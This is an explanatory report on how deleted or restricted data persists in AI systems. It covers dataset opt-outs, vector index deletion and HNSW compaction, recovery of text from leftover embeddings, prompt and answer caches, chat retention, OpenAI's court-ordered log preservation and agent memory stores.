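BigCode collects opt-out requests and applies them when it publishes a new version of its dataset. Version 1.1 left out the code of owners who had asked by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 added requests received by 9 February 2023. BigCode trained its StarCoder model on version 1.2 and released the model in May 2023. Requests that arrived after 9 February were too late for that version, even if they came before the model's release.

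The Stack's terms of use require people who have downloaded the dataset to move to the newest usable version. A removal request to BigCode therefore has some force over other people's copies, which a request to Common Crawl does not. But BigCode cannot check whether people have updated their copies, and replacing a dataset does not change a model already trained on the old version.

LAION immediately stopped distributing its whole dataset, which left researchers without an official copy for eight months. BigCode kept its dataset available, so code whose owners had opted out stayed in circulation until the next version. Immediate withdrawal is easier to justify when the data includes illegal images than when a programmer has a change of mind.

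### Licenses that pass on deletions

Reddit sells AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, access to its users' posts through licensing agreements. In its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit describes a compliance interface that automatically notifies licensees when a user deletes a post or comment, so that they can remove it too.

The interface shortens two parts of the deletion lag, because a licensee doesn't have to revisit Reddit to detect that a post is gone. The licensee still has to delete its own copy. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a licensee must act or what it must do about a model already trained on the post. If the notice arrives after training, the licensee can delete the post from its database without changing the model.

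Anthropic had no such license when Reddit sued it on 4 June 2025. According to PPC Land, Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on Reddit content without permission, breaching the user agreement, which prohibits commercial exploitation without written consent. The complaint cites research in which Anthropic staff, including chief executive Dario Amodei, acknowledged using Reddit comments as training data. Reddit wants damages and a court order against further use. Anthropic said at the time that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself.

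Reddit's case against Anthropic is partly about deleted posts, because a company without a license from Reddit isn't notified when posts are deleted. Such a company could find deletions by revisiting every page it had scraped, but Reddit also objects to Anthropic's software visiting the site at all.

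## What remains in a retrieval system after a document is deleted or closed off?

In the Harlow example, the company controls both the folder that holds the memo and the vector index that its AI assistant searches. But the index holds a separate copy of the memo, usually in separate software. After the manager erases the memo, some process has to detect the change and send the index a delete command for the memo's nine chunks. The index then hides the chunks from searches, often within seconds. It erases them from its files later, and may not start for a long time.

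### Detecting the deletion

In a scheduled sync, a program lists the files in the folder at set times and compares each list with the previous one. If a file is missing from the new list, someone has deleted or moved it. Alternatively, the storage service can send a notice, called a change event, as soon as someone edits or deletes a file. Reddit's interface for notifying licensees about deleted posts works this way. Change events can cut the wait to seconds, but if a notice is lost, perhaps because the receiving program was down, nothing prompts the system to check again. Careful operators therefore also run an occasional full comparison.

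Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for building AI applications. When a customer deletes a document, it stays in Bedrock's vector store until the next sync, and the assistant can go on quoting it until then. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, customers must sync every time they add, change or remove files, and each sync processes only the changes since the last one. AWS warns that new data may take a few more minutes to become searchable after a sync, but it gives no such figure for deletions.

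Customers of Bedrock's managed knowledge base used to start each sync by hand or build their own scheduler. AWS added daily, weekly and monthly schedules in September 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling*, 2026). It suggests daily syncs for fast-changing customer support pages, weekly syncs for policy documents and monthly syncs for reference material. This advice is based on how often documents change, which is a poor guide to how urgently someone may need one deleted. A reference file unchanged for three years can still contain a person's address. On a monthly schedule, an assistant could keep using that file for up to a month after its deletion unless someone started a sync by hand.

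Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches an index of an organization's files and email. Microsoft says it adds new documents from SharePoint, its file-sharing service, to the index daily if at least two people can open them, and updates the index immediately when an indexed document changes. Microsoft does not say whether a deletion counts as a change. If it does, Copilot should stop finding a deleted document immediately.

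### Chunks left behind

Many vector databases store each chunk of a document as an independent record. If a memo is split into nine chunks, nothing links them to the memo unless the developer saved that link somewhere. A program that deletes only the memo's own entry leaves nine chunks that searches can still return.

Edits can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the manager cuts the memo from nine chunks to six, and the software overwrites old chunks by number. The new text replaces chunks one to six, but chunks seven to nine still hold the old text, possibly including the discount paragraph the manager wanted to remove.

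Developers can find and delete all of a document's chunks more easily if every chunk's identifier starts with the document's name. In *Pinecone serverless caching old results*, rachel, a user of the hosted vector database Pinecone, posted code that lists all identifiers with a given prefix, deletes those records and lists them again as a check. She reported that the second list still contained deleted records and that repeated searches returned them too. Asking for a different number of results gave the correct answer, but the deleted records reappeared when she returned to the original number. Pinecone's staff called this unexpected, and the discussion ends without an explanation. The pattern suggests that a cache was storing the answer to each exact request, and that cache could have been in the user's own software.

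OpenAI's developer forum has similar complaints. In *Unable to delete or load Vector Store files*, one participant reproduced a fault in which OpenAI's interface confirmed a deletion but the file usually stayed attached to the vector store. Another needed several attempts to detach a file. In *File_search returns results from deleted files*, a user reported that searches still drew on deleted files. Forum posts can't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to repeat the search after a deletion instead of trusting the confirmation.

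Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested deletion more systematically in *Ghost Echoes*, running 270 trials across five vector databases. In each trial they deleted a record and then repeated a query that had ranked it first. No deleted record appeared in the top 40 results. They waited at least two seconds before repeating the query on Weaviate and Milvus, and at least five on Pinecone, so hiding a record took no longer than that in their small test collections. This part of the lag is negligible compared with a daily sync.

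Data can also remain because a customer deleted the wrong part of the system. AWS warns that deleting a Bedrock knowledge base or its connection to a data source does not delete the vector store. The customer can choose to keep the embeddings in that store.

### Permissions copied or checked

Now suppose the manager keeps the memo but restricts it to the finance department. To enforce this, the retrieval system can store a copy of the memo's permissions beside each chunk in the index, or it can check with the file service, each time a user asks a question, whether that user may open the memo. Using the copy is faster, but the copy can be out of date.

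Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, can use permissions copied from the source into its index. Microsoft says the index applies the permissions last written to it, so a change at the source has no effect until the customer reindexes the affected documents. Sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", work similarly. According to Microsoft, a changed label reaches the index at the next successful indexing run, so if indexing runs daily, a failed run delays the change by another day.

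Bedrock's managed version also copies permissions. AWS says that its record of group membership is only as current as the last sync. An employee who leaves the finance group may therefore keep getting answers from finance documents until the next sync, unless the service also checks permissions live. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains that it does so for Google Drive. The service uses the copied permissions to select candidate documents, then checks with Google Drive that the user can still open each one.

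This combination catches withdrawn access immediately. Someone who gained access after the last sync still won't get the document, because the first filter has already left it out, but this only causes inconvenience. Bedrock does no live check for files in Amazon's S3 storage. AWS explains that S3 has no permission system of its own that Bedrock can copy, so customers write the permission lists themselves.

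#### Closing off a whole site

SharePoint administrators can hide a site from Copilot and organization-wide search without changing who may open its files. For a site with more than 500,000 items, the restriction can take over a week to complete, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Office365ITPros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that the index works file by file, so after the administrator changes the site's setting, a process must find and reindex every file.

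A broader control works much faster. It limits search to a list of up to 100 approved sites and takes effect within an hour, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*. This is probably because software can check a short list of sites during each search without updating the entry for every file.

Hiding a site leaves its files in the index, partly because legal search tools need them there. Copilot also used to be able to find a hidden site's files for users who had recently opened, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove this exception by the end of the month. Before that, a sales representative who had read the memo on Monday could still have found it through Copilot after an administrator hid the site on Tuesday.

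### Confidential emails in Copilot

Organizations can also set a rule that stops Copilot from using any email or document with a confidential label. In early 2026 this rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot summarized them.

Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February attributing the fault to a code error, and on 10 February it said it was rolling out a fix. The fix was still incomplete in mid-February, and Microsoft had not disclosed how many organizations the fault affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). The fault therefore lasted at least three weeks after the first report for some customers, and Microsoft did not say when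 it had begun.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft said nobody saw emails they weren't already authorized to see. That is plausible, since the emails were in users' own folders. But the rule limits what software may do with an email, no matter who is asking. If a law firm promised a client that no AI tool would process the client's papers, a summary shown only to the client's own lawyer would still break that promise.

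After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. Evidently Copilot's search could still reach the email, and the rule only kept its text out of the answer. Such a rule can take effect quickly, but a single coding error can expose everything it covers. Even when the rule works, it falls short of the never-exposed standard, because an assistant that had never had access to the email would not have found any reference to the project.

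### How an HNSW index finds similar text

How a vector database handles a delete command depends on how its index is built. Comparing a query with every stored embedding would be slow in a collection of millions, so most vector databases search approximately. The most common structure for this is a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, in which each embedding is a node linked to a limited number of nearby embeddings.

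The bottom layer of the network contains every node, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the nodes in the layer below it. In the standard design with 16 links per node, about one node in 16 also appears in the next layer up. For a million embeddings, the layers above the bottom one would hold about 62,500, 3,900, 240 and 15 nodes. Nodes in the upper layers are far apart, so a search there can cross most of the collection in a few steps.

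A search for the five embeddings closest to a query goes as follows:

1. The search starts at a fixed entry node in the top layer and measures how far that node and its neighbors are from the query.
2. It moves to the closest neighbor and repeats the comparison until no neighbor is closer than the current node.
3. It drops to the same node one layer down and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best nodes so far, for example 64 of them, and examines their neighbors. When no unexamined neighbor could improve the list, it returns the top five.

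To add an embedding, the database runs a similar search, links the new node to the closest nodes it finds, and links those nodes back to it. If one of those nodes now has too many links, the database drops some of them.

Removing a node is harder because searches for other documents may pass through it. If the database just cut the node out, some of its neighbors could become difficult or impossible to reach. To prevent this, the database has to find every node that links to the deleted one and choose replacement links for each, in every layer where the deleted node appears. The deleted node's own links don't identify all of these nodes, because nodes drop extra links, which leaves some links running in only one direction. Users also keep sending queries while the database makes these repairs.

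### Soft deletion and compaction

To avoid this work, many databases use soft deletion. Searches still pass through the marked node but leave it out of the results.

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) measured how much soft-deleted embeddings slow down searches. In an index of 1,000 Wikipedia embeddings, a query needed 672.7 distance calculations on average, both before and after 50 embeddings were soft-deleted. After those embeddings were truly removed, it needed 669.9, and queries ran about 4 percent faster.

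They also report that 95 percent of the result lists differed between soft deletion and true removal, and conclude that a deleted node still influences other people's searches. In principle it can, because it still affects some of the routes an approximate search takes. But each search in this test computed the query's distance to about two thirds of the collection, so both versions of the index should have found nearly the same neighbors. The difference may have come from how the lists were compared. For example, if the soft-deleted index left out the deleted item without replacing it, its list would be one item shorter every time.

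Compaction removes marked nodes from storage. The database builds a new graph from the remaining embeddings, switches searches over to it and discards the old files. Some databases run a cleanup job at fixed intervals, while others wait until deleted records make up a certain share of a file.

A threshold set as a percentage of the file can take a long time to reach. Suppose a database rewrites a file of 100,000 embeddings once 20 percent of them are marked as deleted. The Harlow memo's nine chunks are 0.009 percent of the file. If the company deleted one such memo every day and nothing else, the database would first rewrite the file after a little over six years. Sarkar and colleagues found the same weakness in log-structured databases. A lower threshold shortens the wait but makes the database rebuild its graph more often.

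With some software, developers have to handle the cleanup themselves. The basic HNSW index in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete command, so an application must filter out deleted items and eventually rebuild the index without them.

### What leftover embeddings reveal

The time between soft deletion and compaction matters most if someone can get hold of the database's files. Ghost Vectors assumes an attacker can, for instance by being an insider, exploiting badly configured cloud storage or using a stolen backup. A person who can only ask the assistant questions does not have access to these files.

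Chakraborttii and colleagues stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and deleted 500 of them with the ordinary command. ChromaDB stopped returning the deleted records, but its files stayed the same size. All 500 embeddings were still readable in the files and matched the originals almost exactly.

The evidence for Weaviate is weaker. Chakraborttii and colleagues could not read its file format, so they inferred that the embeddings remained because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. A database that records deletions first and cleans up later would show the same growth. They call the risk indefinite, but they did not time the cleanup in any database, so their experiment shows only that the embeddings outlast the delete command, not how long they remain.

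A trained model can turn an embedding, which people can't read directly, back into approximate text. The table shows how well an existing model did this. ROUGE-L measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of two texts' wording matches in the same order.

| Original text | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia extracts | 500 | 0.207 | not given |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
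| Synthetic patient records, short | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates |
| Synthetic patient histories, highly structured | 1,000 | 0.290 | all ages and genders |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | below 0.01 | almost nothing |

Any two pieces of English share some words, so scores on this scale need a baseline. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added enough random noise to the Wikipedia embeddings to erase all the original information, the model still scored about 0.073. The 0.207 for Wikipedia is about three times that baseline.

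The recovered names are more convincing, because the model never produced a correct patient surname when given random numbers instead of embeddings. Chakraborttii and colleagues also tested the 50 most distinctive deleted records, whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered such details from nine of these records, and the details could only have come from the deleted embeddings.

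The model had learned from Wikipedia-like text, which may explain why it failed on the real medical notes. After further training on medical text and a change in how the model generates output, the score on such notes rose to 0.232. Part of that rise may not come from the embeddings, because a model trained on clinical notes can produce stock clinical phrases whatever input it receives. The paper reports no random-noise test for the retrained model, so it is unclear how much private detail the model can recover from real notes.

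Chakraborttii and colleagues also say that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. Their test does not establish this. They used three other embedding models to check that the recovered texts were close in meaning to the original, but all of those texts came from embeddings that suited the recovery model. On OpenAI embeddings, which did not suit it, the score fell to 0.020.

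Images were easier to identify. After deleting one photograph of each of 158 people, the researchers matched 99 percent of the leftover embeddings to the right person by comparing them with other photographs still in the database.

### Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key

As a remedy, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's deleted embeddings and destroying the key. Without the key, the encrypted numbers are indistinguishable from random noise, so even a better recovery model would get nothing from them. In their test, encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds and reduced recovery to zero, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. The method also produces a signed record of the deletion.

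The key has to be erased completely. Chakraborttii and colleagues note that if the system keeps its keys in SQLite, a common small database, an ordinary delete command leaves the key's bytes on disk until something overwrites them. The key would then have the same problem the embedding had. They recommend separate security hardware, or software that overwrites the key before deleting it.

In the tests, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings at the moment of deletion, so any earlier copy, such as a backup from the previous night, would still be readable. Overwriting the embeddings with random numbers would have worked just as well for the database's current files. Destroying a key is more useful when the data was encrypted from the start, because all the older copies then become unreadable too. Encrypting from the start is difficult for a vector index, which needs the unencrypted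 numbers to calculate distances.

The paper also compares encryption with rebuilding unevenly. It reports that recovery is as high after a full rebuild as before, but it measures this on a copy of the files made before the rebuild. A copy made before the encryption would allow just as much recovery. If only the current files are considered, a rebuild that leaves out the deleted embeddings also removes them, as long as the old files are erased.

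Encryption also leaves the node in the graph. The index then contained 500 nodes with meaningless numbers, and the share of correct results among a search's top ten fell from 100 to 90.4 percent. An operator who needs accurate search would still have to run compaction, though less urgently.

### Does a deleted record still affect search results?

Ghost Echoes, another paper with Chakraborttii as an author, makes the stronger claim that in HNSW a deleted record goes on influencing the results even for people who have no access to the files. The reasoning is that adding a record changes the links around it, and deleting it does not restore the links that would have existed without it.

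Mukkuzhi and colleagues tested this on 500 invented patient records in ChromaDB. They chose 18 target records and built three versions of the index, which gave 54 trials. In each, they found a query that ranked the target first, saved the top five results, deleted the target and ran the query again. They then calculated the average of the five embeddings before and after, and measured the distance between the two averages:

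drift = ‖average before − average after‖

The median drift was 0.1522 when Mukkuzhi and colleagues deleted the target and 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target produced the larger drift in 53 of the 54 trials, which they take as evidence that the target's influence survived.

But deleting the top result has to change the top five, even in an index with no trace of the record. If the target x disappears and the former sixth result y moves up, four results stay the same, and the drift is

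‖x − y‖ / 5

All the embeddings have length 1, so replacing one record with another produces a drift of 0.1522 when the two have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 (identical records would have a similarity of 1). That similarity is unremarkable for two patient records on related subjects. In the paper's worked example, which has three results in two dimensions, replacing one point with another also accounts for the entire drift of 0.188, although the paper attributes it to distorted paths in the graph.

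The comparison record does not solve the problem, because it was outside the top five. Deleting it should leave the top five unchanged and produce no drift, so the target was bound to score higher. Yet deleting it produced a drift of 0.0412. Random variation between searches doesn't explain this, because the drift was zero when nothing was deleted. Removing a nearby record may have disturbed the search, or the experiment may have had a fault. Mukkuzhi and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

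They also rebuilt the index from scratch without the target and again measured a drift of 0.1522. They conclude that even a full rebuild cannot remove the deleted record's influence. But an index built only from the remaining records is the same as a control that never held the target, apart from randomness in how the graph forms. If its drift matches that of an index that once held the target, the measure reflects the target's expected absence and cannot separate that from any leftover influence.

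The researchers' proposed repair restores the links that existed before the record was added, and they report that it cut the drift to 0.0012. This result is also open to doubt, because by the formula above, a drift that small would require the replacement to be almost identical to the deleted record. Repairing links cannot make two different patient records alike, so either the repaired index still returned the deleted record or the researchers calculated the drift in some other way.

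A better experiment would compare the index after deletion with several indexes built without the deleted record, using the same queries. Those clean indexes will differ slightly from one another because HNSW places nodes in layers at random. Only a difference larger than that variation would count as leftover influence. Mukkuzhi and colleagues give almost the same definition but say that nobody can observe a version of a deployed system that was never exposed to the record. That is true of a customer's account at Pinecone, but in their laboratory they could have built a clean index from the other 499 records.

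Their results do support the narrower privacy claim that someone who asks the same question before and after a deletion can often tell that a record is gone, and may guess its subject from the words that vanish from the search results. This counts as a failure under Garg and colleagues' strict definition of deletion, but not under Godin and Lamontagne's looser one.

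## How long do copies in caches, logs and backups last?

After the Harlow memo is removed from the vector index, parts of it may remain in caches, logs and backups. Caches matter most for the deletion lag because the assistant uses them for its next answer. A log or backup affects answers only after someone reads it, trains a model on it or restores it.

### Stored computation for a prompt

For each token in a prompt, a language model computes two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, calculates a weight for each, and combines their values using those weights. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

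Providers often keep the KV cache after the answer is finished, because many requests begin with the same instructions or documents. OpenAI reuses a stored entry only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. The cache is therefore fairly harmless after a deletion: if retrieval no longer finds the memo, the assistant's next prompt doesn't contain it, and the old entry goes unused until it expires.

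The model can still receive the memo in a long conversation, because many applications resend the whole conversation with each new question, including passages fetched before the deletion. Emptying the KV cache would not help, since the model would process the memo again.

Google's *Context caching* describes a riskier kind of cache that the company has offered, which lets a developer store a document once and then refer to the cache by name instead of resending the document. An assistant could therefore keep answering from the memo after the company that wrote it had deleted it everywhere else. Developers can delete a named cache by hand, but they cannot view its contents, so they would need to know which cache holds the memo. The introduction to Google's newer guide mentions only automatic caching, so named caches may not be available for the latest models.

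The table shows the lifetimes in those guides, in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and in Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud service.

| Service | How long the stored computation lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the customer chooses |
| OpenAI, older models | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with extended storage |
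| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour after the last use |
| Google, named caches | 1 hour by default, with no maximum |
| Microsoft Azure | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes and at most an hour after the last use, or up to 24 hours with extended storage |

OpenAI's figures for its newer models are minimums, and the company warns that the 12-hour setting is not a deletion deadline. Anthropic restarts an entry's expiry timer whenever a request uses the entry, so a prompt sent every four minutes can stay cached all day. Anthropic says that for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to store, it holds the entries in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire.

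An unused cache entry can still reveal that someone submitted a particular prompt. OpenAI describes "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits likely prompts and checks which ones the service has cached. A developer can prevent users from probing each other's entries by giving each user a separate cache key.

### Deleting one passage from stored context

Letting a whole cache entry expire is easier than removing one passage from it. Suppose a prompt contains the memo followed by a sales report. As the model processes the report, it mixes information from the memo into the keys and values of the report's tokens. Deleting only the memo's keys and values therefore leaves some of that information in the cache. To get the state the model would have had without the memo, the software has to recompute everything after it.

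*Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, September 2026) describes a language model that avoids this. The model splits its input into blocks, which were 64 tokens long in the main experiments. An encoder turns each block into memory rows without seeing any other block. A second component, the reader, uses the rows of earlier blocks to generate text without changing them.

No block's rows depend on another block, so deleting a block's rows leaves exactly the memory the model would have had if it had never encoded that block. Wang and Liu prove that this holds for any model weights, provided later blocks keep their position numbers. The remaining memory therefore matches that of a context with an empty slot in the same place, and the gap still shows that something is missing.

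To test how deletion affects answers, Wang and Liu planted a short sequence of tokens followed by a one-token answer in ordinary web text, then repeated the sequence at the end for the model to complete. Before deletion, accuracy ranged from 3 to 82 percent, depending on the model, the length of the text and how far back the answer was. After they deleted the block with the answer, accuracy fell to 0.3 percent or less in all 40 setups. Deleting a neighboring block instead changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

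A second experiment used smaller models with a slightly different design, trained to fill in rare tokens that also appeared in other blocks. Deleting every block that contained the evidence reduced accuracy from about 60 to 36 percent. Accuracy was also about 36 percent when the models could use only the memory of the block they were filling in, so the deletion had removed everything the other blocks contributed. Wang and Liu attribute about 18 points of the remaining accuracy to the memory of that block, and 19 to the model's weights and the block's own text.

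Someone who checked this deletion by asking questions would get the right answer more than a third of the time, even though the stored context held no trace of the deleted blocks. The salary database in the first section had the same problem.

The design also saves time. With the largest model and a context of about 262,000 tokens, deleting a block and generating the next token took about an eighth of a second. A standard model needed 14 to 30 seconds, because it had to recompute the text after the deleted block. But Wang and Liu trained their models on contexts of only 1,024 tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that the models could answer well at that length.

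Developers have to train a new model to use the design rather than add it to an existing one. Wang and Liu's models predicted text about as well as standard models of the same size that encoded word order the same way, but worse than standard models that used a newer method. Their models also took 15 to 24 percent longer to train. The deletion covers only stored context, so a memo used in training would remain in the weights.

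### Caches that return old answers

An answer cache carries a greater risk, because it can return a finished answer without using the index or the model. The simplest kind does this only when a new question matches an old one word for word. A semantic cache also works for similar questions: it computes an embedding of each new question, finds the closest stored question, and returns that question's answer if the similarity is above a set threshold, such as 0.9 on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

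In the Harlow example, suppose a colleague asks at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, "What discount does Harlow Foods get?" The assistant answers "18 percent" and caches the answer for 24 hours. The manager deletes the memo at 9:30, and by 10:45 it is gone from the index. At 3:00 p.m. another colleague asks, "How much do we take off for Harlow?" The two questions have a similarity of 0.93, so the cache returns "18 percent". A search of the index would have found nothing, but the assistant never ran one. The cached answer remains available until 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday.

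This assumes a fixed expiry time, but some caches restart the countdown each time they return an answer, so that popular answers stay available. If someone asked about Harlow once a day, just before the 24 hours were up, the cache could serve the deleted discount indefinitely. For sensitive data, an operator should set a maximum age that repeated use can't extend.

Operators can also purge an answer before it expires, but they have to find it first. A search for "Harlow" would miss a cached reply such as "Our largest discount is 18 percent, for a food company in Leeds." If the cache records which chunks went into each answer, the operator can delete every answer that used the memo. Before returning a cached answer, the software can also check that its sources have not been deleted and that the user is still allowed to open them. This adds a quick lookup to each question.

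Without such records, the safest option is to empty the whole cache. The assistant can generate the answers again, though it will be slower and more expensive to run for a while. The operator has to wait until the memo is gone from the index before emptying the cache, or the next question could put the discount back. A request already in progress can also put it back, so emptying the cache again a few minutes later is worthwhile.

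### Deleted chats

Providers also keep records of users' conversations. A deleted chat normally does not affect later answers, unless the assistant has saved a memory from it or the provider trains a model on it.

When a user deletes a chat, ChatGPT removes it from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The deadline doesn't apply if OpenAI has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account. OpenAI gives no time limit for these de-identified chats. A user probably couldn't have one deleted later, because OpenAI could no longer tell which chats were theirs.

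A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI does not train on these chats while they remain temporary. If the sales manager uploads the memo to ChatGPT and it is saved to the Library, the file stays there after the chat is deleted.

Under the consumer terms it introduced in 2025, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. It can keep chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, but it says it leaves deleted chats out of future training. If its safety systems flag a chat for breaking its rules, Anthropic can keep the chat for up to two years.

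According to Google's 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, people read some chats to help improve the company's services. Google kept those chats for up to three years after disconnecting them from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. By default, it automatically deleted other chats after 18 months. If a user turned off chat history, Google still stored new chats for up to 72 hours.

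These periods apply only to the text of a chat. As with web pages, a model already trained on that text can stay in use long after the text is deleted.

### Backups and restored records

Companies rarely edit backups to remove a single record. Backups are meant to stay unchanged to protect them from accidents and attacks, and one backup file may hold many customers' data in compressed form. Most companies instead let old backups expire. Google Cloud's schedule allows about two months to delete data from active systems and up to six months to delete it from backups, so deleted data may exist only in the backups for roughly four months. OpenAI says its backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days.

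The assistant can start using the deleted memo again if the company restores a backup that contains it. Suppose the company makes a backup on Sunday night, the manager deletes the memo on Monday, and the file server fails on Friday. An administrator restores Sunday's backup, and the memo reappears in the shared folder. At the next hourly sync, the software indexes it as a new file, and the assistant starts quoting the discount again. Every program has worked as designed, so nobody gets a warning.

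To prevent this, the company can keep a list of deleted records, with each record's identifier and when it was deleted. After restoring a backup, the administrator again deletes every record that the list shows was deleted after the backup was made, and only then turns on the sync and lets users in. The list should also include restrictions, or the memo could come back with its old permissions.

The company has to store the list outside the backup, because restoring the backup would otherwise replace the list with Sunday's version, which doesn't mention the memo. It also has to keep each entry at least until the last backup containing the record is deleted. The identifiers should be random codes, because a file name such as "Harlow 18 percent" would preserve the deleted fact.

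A similar problem can occur in the Cassandra database when one of its servers goes offline. By default, Cassandra keeps deletion markers, called tombstones, for ten days. A server that is offline for longer may return with a deleted record whose tombstone the other servers have discarded. Those servers can then treat the record as new data and copy it back.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI's deletions

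A lawsuit can suspend a provider's normal deletion schedule, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organizations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles, and in January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs.

Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. In an *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, she noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order, and that the plaintiffs' figures suggested a significant volume of deleted chats. She told OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user requested the deletion or privacy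 law required it.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. Wang denied its request for reconsideration three days later in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025). At a hearing on 27 May, she said the order was "not forever" and the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

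The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and the API, which companies use to build their own assistants, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt. So were API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their prompts. If Harlow's supplier had run its assistant on the API without such an agreement, every prompt that included a passage from the memo would have gone into the preserved logs.

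OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had listed, many of them news sites.

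On 22 October OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The set may begin in April because OpenAI's systems could still have held chats that users deleted in the 30 days before the order. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. If so, the preserved chats cannot affect ChatGPT's answers, but they still exist more than a year after their users deleted them.

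On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. A lawyer for several of the newspapers accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied on 14 August that the request misrepresented events and treated routine legal practice as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

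## Why do AI agents recall what users told them to forget?

An agent routinely uses its long-term memory, unlike logs and backups, and often does so from the start of every session. The agent wrote much of that memory itself, so when users delete their own words, the agent's version may remain.

### How an agent remembers

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, because its weights don't change and its only input is the text in its prompt. Developers give an agent memory by adding a store outside the model. Software writes facts from each conversation into the store, later merges or summarizes them, and searches the store when a new question comes in, much as a RAG system searches documents.

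In the Harlow example, the agent could still quote the discount from its summary after the memo was deleted. The summary is a separate record with its own identifier, so a delete command that names only the original leaves the summary in place. The same happens when a user deletes a message that the agent has already summarized.

Memory systems differ in how much they rewrite conversations. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three systems. MemoryBank keeps the original messages and adds daily summaries. Nemori rewrites each stretch of conversation on one topic as a short narrative. LightMem merges its summaries in the background and doesn't keep the original text, so a user who wants to delete something may find only entries that mix several conversations.

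Some systems also rank unused memories lower over time. Ding and colleagues point out that this doesn't satisfy a deletion request, because the right query can still retrieve a low-ranked memory.

### Deleting a chat or deleting a memory

ChatGPT stores chats and saved memories separately, and OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a remembered fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the fact, and any other copies, which may be in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files or connected apps. Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

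Turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything ChatGPT has already remembered. OpenAI says saved memories last until the user deletes them, whereas details ChatGPT picks up from past chats change as it updates what is useful to remember. Those details may therefore disappear without the user asking, but the user can't count on that.

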